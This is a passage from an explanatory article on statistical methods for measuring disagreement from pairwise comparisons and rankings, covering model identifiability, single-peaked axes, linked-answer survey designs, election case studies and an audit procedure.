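| Pairs and sets of three, groups known to be equal | Yes | Chierichetti and colleagues |
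| Pairs and sets of three, group sizes unknown | Not always | Zhao and Xia |
| Sets of two, three and four | Yes | Zhao and Xia |
| Complete rankings of three options | Not always | Zhao and colleagues |
| Complete rankings of four or more options | Yes | Zhao and colleagues |

The example below, built in the same way as their proofs, shows what can go wrong. Each of its two populations has a larger group with 14/19 of the voters (74%) and a smaller one with 5/19 (26%). Within each group, all options other than a are equally strong.

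| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a in the larger group, relative to each rival | 1 | 2 |
| Strength of a in the smaller group, relative to each rival | 4 | 1/2 |
| Share who choose a from a pair | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Share who choose a from three options | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| Share who choose a from four options | 33.5% | 33.2% |

In the first population, most people see no difference between the options and a minority likes option a. In the second, most people like option a and a minority dislikes it. If there are only three options, each ranking is held by the same share of voters in both populations, so every measure of disagreement in the earlier sections takes the same value in both. An analyst would measure the disagreement correctly but could describe the groups behind it in two incompatible ways.

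With four options, the populations differ, in line with the theorem about sets of four. But the difference in a's share is only 0.23 percentage points. A surveyor would need about 175,000 answers to a single four-way question to reduce the standard error to half that difference. A realistic survey may therefore be unable to find the groups, even when the data provably determine them in principle.

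Analysts can easily overlook the possibility that different groups fit the same rankings equally well. In 2008, Gormley and Murphy fitted four Plackett-Luce groups to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted them as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues prove that k groups are not identifiable when there are 2k − 1 options or fewer. Four groups would therefore need at least eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit the Irish rankings equally well. Zhao and colleagues do not show that such a set exists for these rankings, but they argue that a study of this kind should discuss whether its blocs are unique.

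The result for longer lists is more encouraging. With m options, where m is at least six, complete rankings determine the groups in nearly all cases if there are at most k! groups, where k is (m − 2)/2 rounded down. That allows two groups for six options and 24 for ten.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that when people judge language models' answers, choices between two answers are not enough to learn about unobserved differences in taste, and that developers need preferences over three. This is compatible with the theorem by Zhang and colleagues, which assumes exactly two groups and that Bradley-Terry holds in each. A surveyor who doesn't know the number of groups should not rely on that theorem.

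### Voters who do not fit the axis

Single-peakedness fails if some voters judge the options by a second criterion. The neighbour-difference formula then gives the wrong first-choice shares, and we can calculate the error exactly.

Take an option x in a set S, with neighbours l and r on the axis. The formula gives x a share of p_xr − p_lx. A voter who prefers x to both neighbours adds 1 to the count for x. A voter who prefers both neighbours to x subtracts 1, and everyone else adds 0. But the true first-choice share should count only voters who prefer x to everything else in S. Therefore:

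calculated share − true share = (share who prefer x to both neighbours but prefer some other option in S to x) − (share who prefer both neighbours to x)

No voter who fits the axis belongs to either of these groups, so if a share e of voters does not fit, the error is at most e in either direction, as mentioned earlier.

For an option at the end of the axis, the formula counts everyone who prefers it to its only neighbour, so the calculated share can be too high but never too low. For the middle option in a set of three, there is no other option that a voter could prefer after placing it above both neighbours, which leaves:

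calculated share of the middle option = share who rank it first − share who rank it last

In their proof, Ouaguenouni and colleagues set the share of people who rank the middle option last to zero, as single-peakedness requires. If some people do rank it last, the middle option looks less popular than it is, and one or both of the end options look more popular. In sets of three options, a false axis therefore exaggerates the division between the two ends.

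A clearly negative share shows that the assumed axis is false, but the formula gives the middle option a negative share only if more voters rank it last than first. If 25% of voters rank it first and 20% rank it last, the formula gives 5%, which is believable even though the axis is false.

Suppose a town is choosing between a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive road, and the mid-priced one would run through a park. Most voters care about cost, but 30% care about the park and rank the mid-priced road last.

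| Ranking | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Cheap, medium, expensive | 30% |
| Medium, cheap, expensive | 10% |
| Medium, expensive, cheap | 10% |
| Expensive, medium, cheap | 20% |
| Cheap, expensive, medium | 15% |
| Expensive, cheap, medium | 15% |

A pairwise survey would find that 60% prefer cheap to medium, 50% prefer medium to expensive and 55% prefer cheap to expensive. On the cost axis, the calculated share of voters who rank the medium road first is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which is impossible. The analyst might then look for another axis that passes the pairwise test and find one with the cheap road in the middle. Like the false positive that Smeulders describes, this axis has no connection with how most voters think.

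| | True | Cost axis (fails) | Cheap in the middle (passes) | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice share, cheap | 45% | 60% | 15% | 40% |
| First-choice share, medium | 20% | −10% | 40% | 29% |
| First-choice share, expensive | 35% | 50% | 45% | 31% |
| Rank variance, cheap | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Rank variance, medium | 0.49 | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Rank variance, expensive | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

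The cost axis gives impossible results, since a variance cannot be negative and a rank variance cannot exceed 1 with three options, but it puts the three roads in the right order on both measures. The axis that passes the test gives possible but badly misleading results, because it makes the cheap road look like a compromise that hardly anyone feels strongly about. An analyst who finds a negative share would do better to investigate why than to search for an axis that removes it.

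An option's rank variance depends on first-choice shares in every set of three that contains it, so small errors in those shares can add up. One voter can distort at most (m − 1)²/4 of these sets in the same direction, where m is the number of options, and each set counts twice in the formula. If a share e of voters is off the axis, the rank variance can therefore be wrong by at most e(m − 1)²/2. With ten options and 5% of voters off the axis, this bound is about 2, compared with a rank variance of 8.25 for every option in a uniform population. An error of this size could account for small differences between options, but not large ones.

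### Why simulated single-peaked voters tend to agree

Ouaguenouni and colleagues simulated several kinds of population with 256 options and used the skewness and excess kurtosis of each option's positions to judge whether their distribution had one peak or two. For most options in the single-peaked and Plackett-Luce populations, the results pointed to one peak. The same was true when voters and options were points in space and voters preferred the nearest options.

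Options moved towards the two-peaked region in *Mallows mixtures*. In the Mallows model, voters' rankings cluster around a central ranking, and a ranking is less likely the more swaps separate it from the centre. A mixture has several central rankings, one for each hidden group in the population.

Ouaguenouni and colleagues comment that the one-peaked populations involve less disagreement. For the single-peaked population, this is mainly because of how they sampled the voters. Their method makes every single-peaked ranking on the axis equally likely, and many more of these rankings start with a middle option than with an end option. With five options, the numbers of rankings that start with each option, from left to right, are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. With 256 options, about 95% of simulated voters have a favourite within 16 places of the centre, so most voters agree that the best options are near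 the middle.

The appendix to the paper explains this effect and mentions another method, which first picks each voter's favourite uniformly at random from the axis. Neither method shows what single-peakedness itself implies. If half the voters rank 256 options from left to right and half rank them from right to left, everyone's preferences are single-peaked, but the population is as polarised as possible. Half the voters then place each option in one position and half in another, so the excess kurtosis of its positions is −2, the lowest possible value. Single-peakedness is therefore not evidence of consensus.

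The Plackett-Luce result has a different explanation. As shown earlier, the model keeps the correlation between preferring a to b and preferring a to c below 1/2 for all strengths. Changing the strengths would change which options voters favour, but it could not produce two opposed camps.

### Two-peaked positions in real elections

Ouaguenouni and colleagues made the same calculations for 208 candidates in Glasgow council elections, 201 in New South Wales Legislative Assembly elections, and the candidates in the 2017 French survey. The results covered the whole range of possible combinations of skewness and kurtosis, instead of clustering near the values for a uniform population. Mark Speakman, one of the New South Wales candidates whose positions suggested two clusters, had a distribution with two clear peaks.

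Fitting Plackett-Luce to the pairwise totals from Speakman's election would probably have hidden this pattern, because the model can barely represent voters who consistently rank the same candidate above or below all the others. A single-peaked model with Speakman near one end of the axis might have reproduced it. But Spanjaard and Weng's tests on Glasgow and Irish ballots suggest that few real elections are close enough to single-peaked for an analyst to rely on such a model.

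Two peaks for one candidate do not prove that the voters form two camps on everything. In the car and bus example, voters place the car either first or last, but those who agree about the car disagree about the buses. A population can also fall in the one-peaked region when it has more than one peak. In the mostly middle population with 15 options, voters place option a first, eighth or last. The excess kurtosis of these positions is −0.38, which is higher than for a uniform population, so this method would classify the population as having one peak.

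The election results also depend on who completed their ballots. Ouaguenouni and colleagues note that Marine Le Pen received roughly 20% of the vote, considerably more than the complete rankings suggest. If 20% of voters rank one of 11 candidates first and 80% rank that candidate last, but the supporters are only a quarter as likely to complete the ballot, the candidate will be ranked first on only about 6% of completed ballots.

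| | All voters | Voters with complete rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Share who rank the candidate first | 20% | 5.9% |
| Rank variance | 16 | 5.5 |
| Skewness | −1.5 | −3.75 |
| Excess kurtosis | 0.25 | 12.1 |

The complete rankings make a candidate with substantial support appear to have very few supporters. They would seem to be much better data than a table of pairs because they contain every voter's full order, and a reader could not tell from them that supporters are missing.

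## Choosing further questions when neither assumption is safe

Complete rankings make both assumptions unnecessary, but many people will not rank a long list, and those who do may differ from the rest. Much shorter tasks can supply most of the missing information if the same person answers at least two related questions.

### Three ways to ask for more

Ouaguenouni and colleagues propose two designs built from ordinary pairwise comparisons. In a *chain*, a respondent compares two options, then compares the winner with a third, and so on. In a *ranking*, a respondent puts a small set of options in order. A surveyor can also choose several pairs in advance, ask the same person about all of them and keep the answers linked.

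| Design | Questions about a, b and c | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | a or b, then the winner or c | First choice among the three, and p_ab |
| Ranking | All three in order | First choice in every set within the three, and the order itself |
| Linked pairs | a or b, and a or c | p_ab, p_ac and a's position among the three |

No design that asks each person for a single comparison can do the same. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that estimating first choices from a set of k options takes at least k − 1 comparisons per person, because the comparisons have to connect all k options. A chain meets this minimum. Ranking five options takes about seven comparisons instead of the chain's four, but it reveals the person's first choice in all 26 sets of two or more of those options.

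A surveyor who uses chains should vary the order of the options. An option in the opening pair has to win twice, while the one that enters last has to win only once. If respondents occasionally click the wrong answer, the last option has an advantage.

Showing all three options on one screen is even simpler, but it makes the compromise effect and the other context effects described earlier more likely.

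### Two linked answers about the same option

Calculating rank variance requires p_abc(a). A surveyor can find it by asking everyone in a sample both "a or b?" and "a or c?" and counting those who choose a both times.

| Answers | What they reveal |
|---|---|
| a over b, a over c | a is first |
| a over b, c over a | The ranking is c-a-b |
| b over a, a over c | The ranking is b-a-c |
| b over a, c over a | a is last |

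The two answers always determine a's position among the three. In the first and last rows they do not determine the order of b and c, but the rank variance of a does not depend on that order. A platform that prefers not to store individual answers can add each respondent's pair of answers to a running total and delete the originals.

With a longer list, the surveyor does not have to estimate every set of three separately. Suppose each respondent compares a with two rivals drawn at random from the other m − 1 options. Let p be the share of all these answers that favour a, and q the share of respondents who choose a both times. Then:

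rank variance of a = (m − 1)p + (m − 1)(m − 2)q − (m − 1)²p²

The first two terms add up to the average squared number of rivals that a beats, and the last is the square of the average number. With ten options, if a wins half its comparisons, the formula simplifies to 20.25 minus 36 times the share of people who choose a in one comparison and the rival in the other. In a uniform population, a third of people do so, and the rank variance is 8.25.

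In the example of the car and nine near-identical buses, a third of respondents would give mixed answers about the car if Plackett-Luce held. Nobody would actually do so, since everyone ranks the car either first or last. The formula therefore gives the true rank variance of 20.25 instead of the model's 8.25. A few dozen respondents would be enough to detect the error.

In less extreme cases the surveyor needs more people. With 1,000 respondents, drawn from a population whose rankings of ten options are uniformly distributed, the standard error of the estimated rank variance is about 0.54. Asking each person all nine questions about option a would reveal its exact position in their ranking, so the surveyor could also estimate the skewness and kurtosis of its rank. Divisiveness requires more data than rank variance because the surveyor has to estimate a separate gap for every rival.

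Unlike chains of three, linked pairs can also show whether disputes with no option in common divide the same people.

### Why surveyors should not fill in unasked pairs

A respondent's answers to a chain of questions can imply answers to questions they weren't asked. If they prefer a to b, and then c to a, they must also prefer c to b. Adding these inferred answers to the pairwise table can badly distort it.

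Ouaguenouni and colleagues give an example in which half the voters rank the options a-c-b and half rank them b-c-a, so the true share who prefer c to a is 1/2. Each voter completes a chain of three, with the options appearing in random order.

Voters with the ranking a-c-b always finish with a as the winner, so the analyst can record that they prefer a to c. Voters with the ranking b-c-a finish with b as the winner, which doesn't reveal how they rank a and c. The analyst learns that they prefer c to a only if a and c form the opening pair, which occurs in two of the six possible orders.

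| Ranking | Share of voters | Chance of revealing a or c | Share of all voters recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| a-c-b | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 prefer a |
| b-c-a | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 prefer c |

Among the recorded answers, the share preferring c to a is (1/6) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 1/4, half the true figure. Neither a larger sample nor more randomisation would help, because whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been.

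The second comparison in a chain has the same problem even when the analyst makes no inferences. If every chain opens with a and b, only people who prefer a to b go on to compare a with c. In a uniform population, two thirds of them choose a, although only half of the whole population prefers a to c. The analyst can safely use only the opening comparison and the final winner. The surveyor can get a full ranking by asking one further question whenever the order of the three is still unclear.

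### Linked pairs in the French and Brazilian election studies

The largest application of linked answers to measuring disagreement is Navarrete and colleagues' study of the 2022 French and Brazilian elections, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in January 2024. The proposals formed 7,140 possible pairs in France and 2,211 in Brazil, too many to ask anyone about one by one.

The French website instead showed four to six proposals per screen. Participants approved, rejected or skipped each one, then ranked the ones they approved. Ranking four proposals gives six pairwise preferences. The Brazilian site showed five proposals per screen, but gave some participants ordinary pairs. A random code stored in the browser linked each participant's answers without using a name. Navarrete and colleagues based their main results only on the rankings, which supplied 217,034 preferences in France and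 49,390 in Brazil.

Because the answers were linked, the researchers could calculate divisiveness. In France, the most divisive proposal was a constituent assembly to found a Sixth Republic. On average, its win rate was 53.6 percentage points higher among people who had chosen it over a given rival than among those who had chosen the rival. It was the 11th most popular of the 120 proposals. In Brazil, the most divisive proposal was repealing the government spending ceiling, which scored 70.7 points and ranked 41st of 67 in popularity. Popularity explained less than 3% of the variation in divisiveness in France and about 12% in Brazil.

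The ranking of the most divisive proposals is much less stable than the ranking of the most popular ones. When Navarrete and colleagues replaced win rates with Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, the popularity rankings hardly changed. The new divisiveness rankings were almost unrelated to the old ones, with a Kendall correlation of −0.09 in France and −0.01 in Brazil, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The French popularity ranking was also 87.7% robust to the removal of single proposals, compared with 33.9% for the divisiveness ranking.

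Too little data is probably part of the reason. The French data average about 30 preferences per pair, so a pair that splits evenly leaves about 15 people in each group. Chance differences between such small groups inflate divisiveness, because the measure ignores their direction. The paper estimates that the French popularity ranking needed about 40,000 preferences to settle and the divisiveness ranking about 300,000, more than the main analysis contained. A supplementary estimate using a different criterion is 200,000, nearly all the preferences in that analysis.

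The design also leaves out some of a proposal's opponents. In France, participants sorted only proposals they had approved, so someone who rejected a proposal never ranked it. As in the chain example, whether a preference is recorded can depend on the preference itself. In France, the popularity order based on approvals had a Kendall correlation of only 0.3 with the one based on sorting.

One person's answers can form a cycle when joined across screens, such as a over b, b over c and c over a. Navarrete and colleagues report no cycle in 82.6% of the triplets they checked in France and 74.6% in Brazil. Tossing a coin for every answer would give 75%. The Brazilian figure is hard to reconcile with the 89.2% of repeated pairs that participants there ordered the same way, so the measure may reflect something other than careless answers. Whatever the cause, an analyst should check linked answers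 for cycles before treating them as parts of a ranking.

### What a guarantee costs

Ouaguenouni and colleagues calculate how many people a survey needs to be confident that every first-choice share is accurate. If there are Q shares to estimate, each within an error ε, the number of answers needed for each set of options is:

ln(2Q/δ) / (2ε²)

Here δ is the acceptable chance that at least one estimated share is off by more than the allowed error. With ten options, there are 45 pairs with two shares each, so Q is 90. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), each pair needs about 1,638 answers, which requires about 74,000 people in total if each answers one question. There are 120 sets of three with three shares each, so Q is 360 and each set needs about 1,915 answers.

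| Design | Shares it estimates | Comparisons per person | People | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | Pairs only | 1 | 74,000 | 74,000 |
| Chains of three | Sets of three | 2 | 230,000 | 460,000 |
| Rankings of five | Sets of three | about 7 | 23,000 | 161,000 |
| Rankings of all ten | Sets of three | about 22 | 1,900 | 42,000 |

Rankings need fewer people because each one covers several sets of three. A ranking of five options covers ten sets, and a ranking of ten covers all 120. The table uses the formula for rankings in the paper's appendix, which conflicts with the one in the main text. The main text divides the number of people by k log k for rankings of k options, which would mean that rankings of three need far fewer people than chains of three. This can't be right, because someone who ranks three options still gives only one first choice from one set of three.

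The appendix also shows how to find the shortest task for a given number of people. Dividing 230,000 by the number of people gives the number of sets of three that each ranking must contain. With 5,000 people that is 46, so each person would have to rank eight options, which contain 56 sets of three and take about 16 comparisons. With 1,000 people, even complete rankings would not be enough for the guarantee.

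Few surveys need the guarantee behind these figures, which covers all 360 shares at once for any population. The figures also assume that each person completes only one task. If everyone completed ten chains on different sets, 23,000 people would be enough. About 400 answers are enough to estimate a single chosen share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, so 400 people who each complete five chains can cover five important sets of three.

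The guarantee is also a poor guide to the error in most measures of disagreement. The rank variance of one option among ten depends on the shares for 36 sets of three, each counted twice. If every share were wrong by 0.05 in the same direction, the rank variance would be wrong by 3.6. In practice the errors largely cancel, so 1,000 people answering two questions each can estimate the rank variance with a standard error of 0.54. A surveyor should therefore plan the sample to estimate the chosen measure accurately, rather than every share in the table.

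### Separating lasting disagreement from inconsistency

All these designs assume that people would give the same answers if asked again. Repeating a question to some of them shows how often they do.

Suppose a person chooses a over b with probability r, which may differ from person to person, and the average of r is p. Two answers from the same person conflict with probability 2r(1 − r), and answers from two different people conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). After averaging the first over everyone, the gap between them is twice the variance of r. Saravanan and colleagues score a choice of a as +1 and a choice of b as −1, and define *persistent disagreement* as the variance between people in their average score. This is four times the variance of r, so:

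disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = persistent disagreement / 2

For an evenly split question, persistent disagreement is 1 if everyone has a firm view and 0 if everyone is equally undecided.

In the French study, participants reversed their order for 20.8% of repeated pairs. On a question that split evenly, two people would disagree half the time. If the average reversal rate applied to that question, about 58% of the visible disagreement, or (0.5 − 0.208) / 0.5, would reflect lasting differences between people, and the rest would be inconsistency. The Brazilian reversal rate of 10.8% gives 78%.

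The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know r. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which makes disagreement look more lasting than it is. The surveyor can reduce this by leaving a gap between the two questions and swapping the positions of the options. Swapping also exposes people who always click the same side, since they will contradict themselves.

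A longer gap can reveal real changes of mind as well as wavering. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a design that helps separate the two. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and six of these choices appeared twice in every session. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports a similar study with ten sessions over two weeks. People's answers were less stable for comparisons they found difficult, so a surveyor should repeat hard questions as well as easy ones.

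Inconsistency also makes a divided population look less divided. Suppose everyone has a fixed ranking but answers any question wrongly with probability e. The covariance between a person's answers to two different questions shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2e)². This factor equals 1 minus twice the rate at which people contradict themselves, so we can estimate it by repeating questions. At the French rate, it is 0.58. In the two-camp population with three options, the rank variance calculated from linked answers would be 0.79 instead of 1 for a, and 0.21 instead of 0 for the compromise option b. Dividing the covariances by 0.58 corrects both figures, provided that mistakes are independent and equally common on every question.

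Two answers per person are not enough to measure how strongly people feel. Aiyer and Shao study how many repeats are needed to rank options by their average utility when each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The obvious method estimates each person's utilities, cuts off any estimates outside the permitted range and averages the results. Cutting off extreme estimates biases the average, so this method can need a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference between two options' average utilities. Better methods need a number that grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this in general. One of these better methods varies the number of repeats at random, so that most people answer only a few. A surveyor who only wants to know how people rank the options doesn't need this extra data.

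### When people have no answer

An option to abstain shows directly how many answers were forced. Suppose 60% choose a and 40% choose b. When the surveyor adds a "no preference" button, 50% choose a, 30% choose b and 20% use the button. The lead is still 20 points, but a quarter of b's apparent supporters had been choosing at random. Estimating the share of forced answers also takes fewer answers with a button. The guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues give requires only one sixteenth as many as with repeated pairs.

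In the example, people without a preference divide evenly when forced to choose. If they tend to click the first option instead, the forced result is biased as well as noisy, which is another reason to vary the order. Navarrete and colleagues offered a "don't have preference" button to the Brazilian participants who saw ordinary pairs, but left those answers out of their analysis.

People may decline to choose for opposite reasons. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference, where nothing important is at stake, from conflict, where strongly held priorities favour different options. Their example of conflict is a choice between saving one's mother and saving 1,000 strangers. Similarly, someone may be indifferent between two bus colours but torn between a hospital and a school. A mediator would treat these cases very differently,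 so it is worth offering separate buttons for "I don't mind" and "I can't decide".

In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn one person's preferences. Even a single button that did not distinguish between the two reasons for indecision helped. They also point out that the questions themselves cause some of the inconsistency in people's answers. Someone who wants a fair overall result may be unable to judge one case without knowing what happens in the others, so their answer may depend on what they imagine.

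### An audit procedure

A surveyor can combine these designs by asking everyone for pairwise comparisons and using a smaller sample to check the assumption. Adding this *audit* to an ordinary pairwise survey takes five steps.

1. Before collecting any data, choose the measure of disagreement and decide how large an error would be acceptable.
2. Ask everyone about randomly chosen pairs, with the two options in random positions.
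3. Select some respondents at random for extra questions. Ask them chains of three or linked pairs about the options that matter most, and repeat one earlier question with the options swapped. Give some of them buttons for indifference and indecision.
4. Compare this group's ordinary pairwise answers with everyone else's. A clear difference suggests that the extra questions put some people off, as long ballots seem to have done with Le Pen's supporters.
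5. Calculate the measure twice, once from everyone's pairs under the assumption and once from the linked answers without it.

The surveyor should keep the assumption only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two results lies entirely within the acceptable error. Suppose Plackett-Luce gives an option a rank variance of 8.25 and the acceptable error is 2. If 1,000 people's linked answers give 9.0, the difference is 0.75, with an interval from about −0.3 to 1.8, so the surveyor can keep the assumption. If they give 11.0, the interval is about 1.8 to 3.7, which extends past 2, so the surveyor should drop the assumption and report 11.0. These intervals ignore the error in the Plackett-Luce estimate, which is small if the main survey is large.

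An ordinary significance test would rarely reject the assumption after a small audit and would nearly always reject it after a very large one. Under this rule, by contrast, a small audit makes the assumption harder to accept. With only 100 people, the interval would extend more than three points either side of the estimate, so it could never fit within an acceptable error of 2. The surveyor would have to question more people or do without the assumption.

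Single-peakedness can be checked more directly, because it implies that nobody ranks the middle option of three last. The surveyor asks the same people to compare the middle option with each of the other two and counts the share who reject it both times. If mistakes are independent and equally common, they can explain a share of at most half the rate at which people contradict themselves on repeated questions, or about 10% at the French rate. If the share is clearly higher, some voters do not fit the axis.

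A surveyor who audits a few options learns little about the others. If the audit fails because two options are near-duplicates, the surveyor can merge them and repeat the audit. If it fails with no obvious cause, the safest course is to drop the assumption for the whole list and ask the remaining respondents to rank a few options at a time instead of comparing single pairs.
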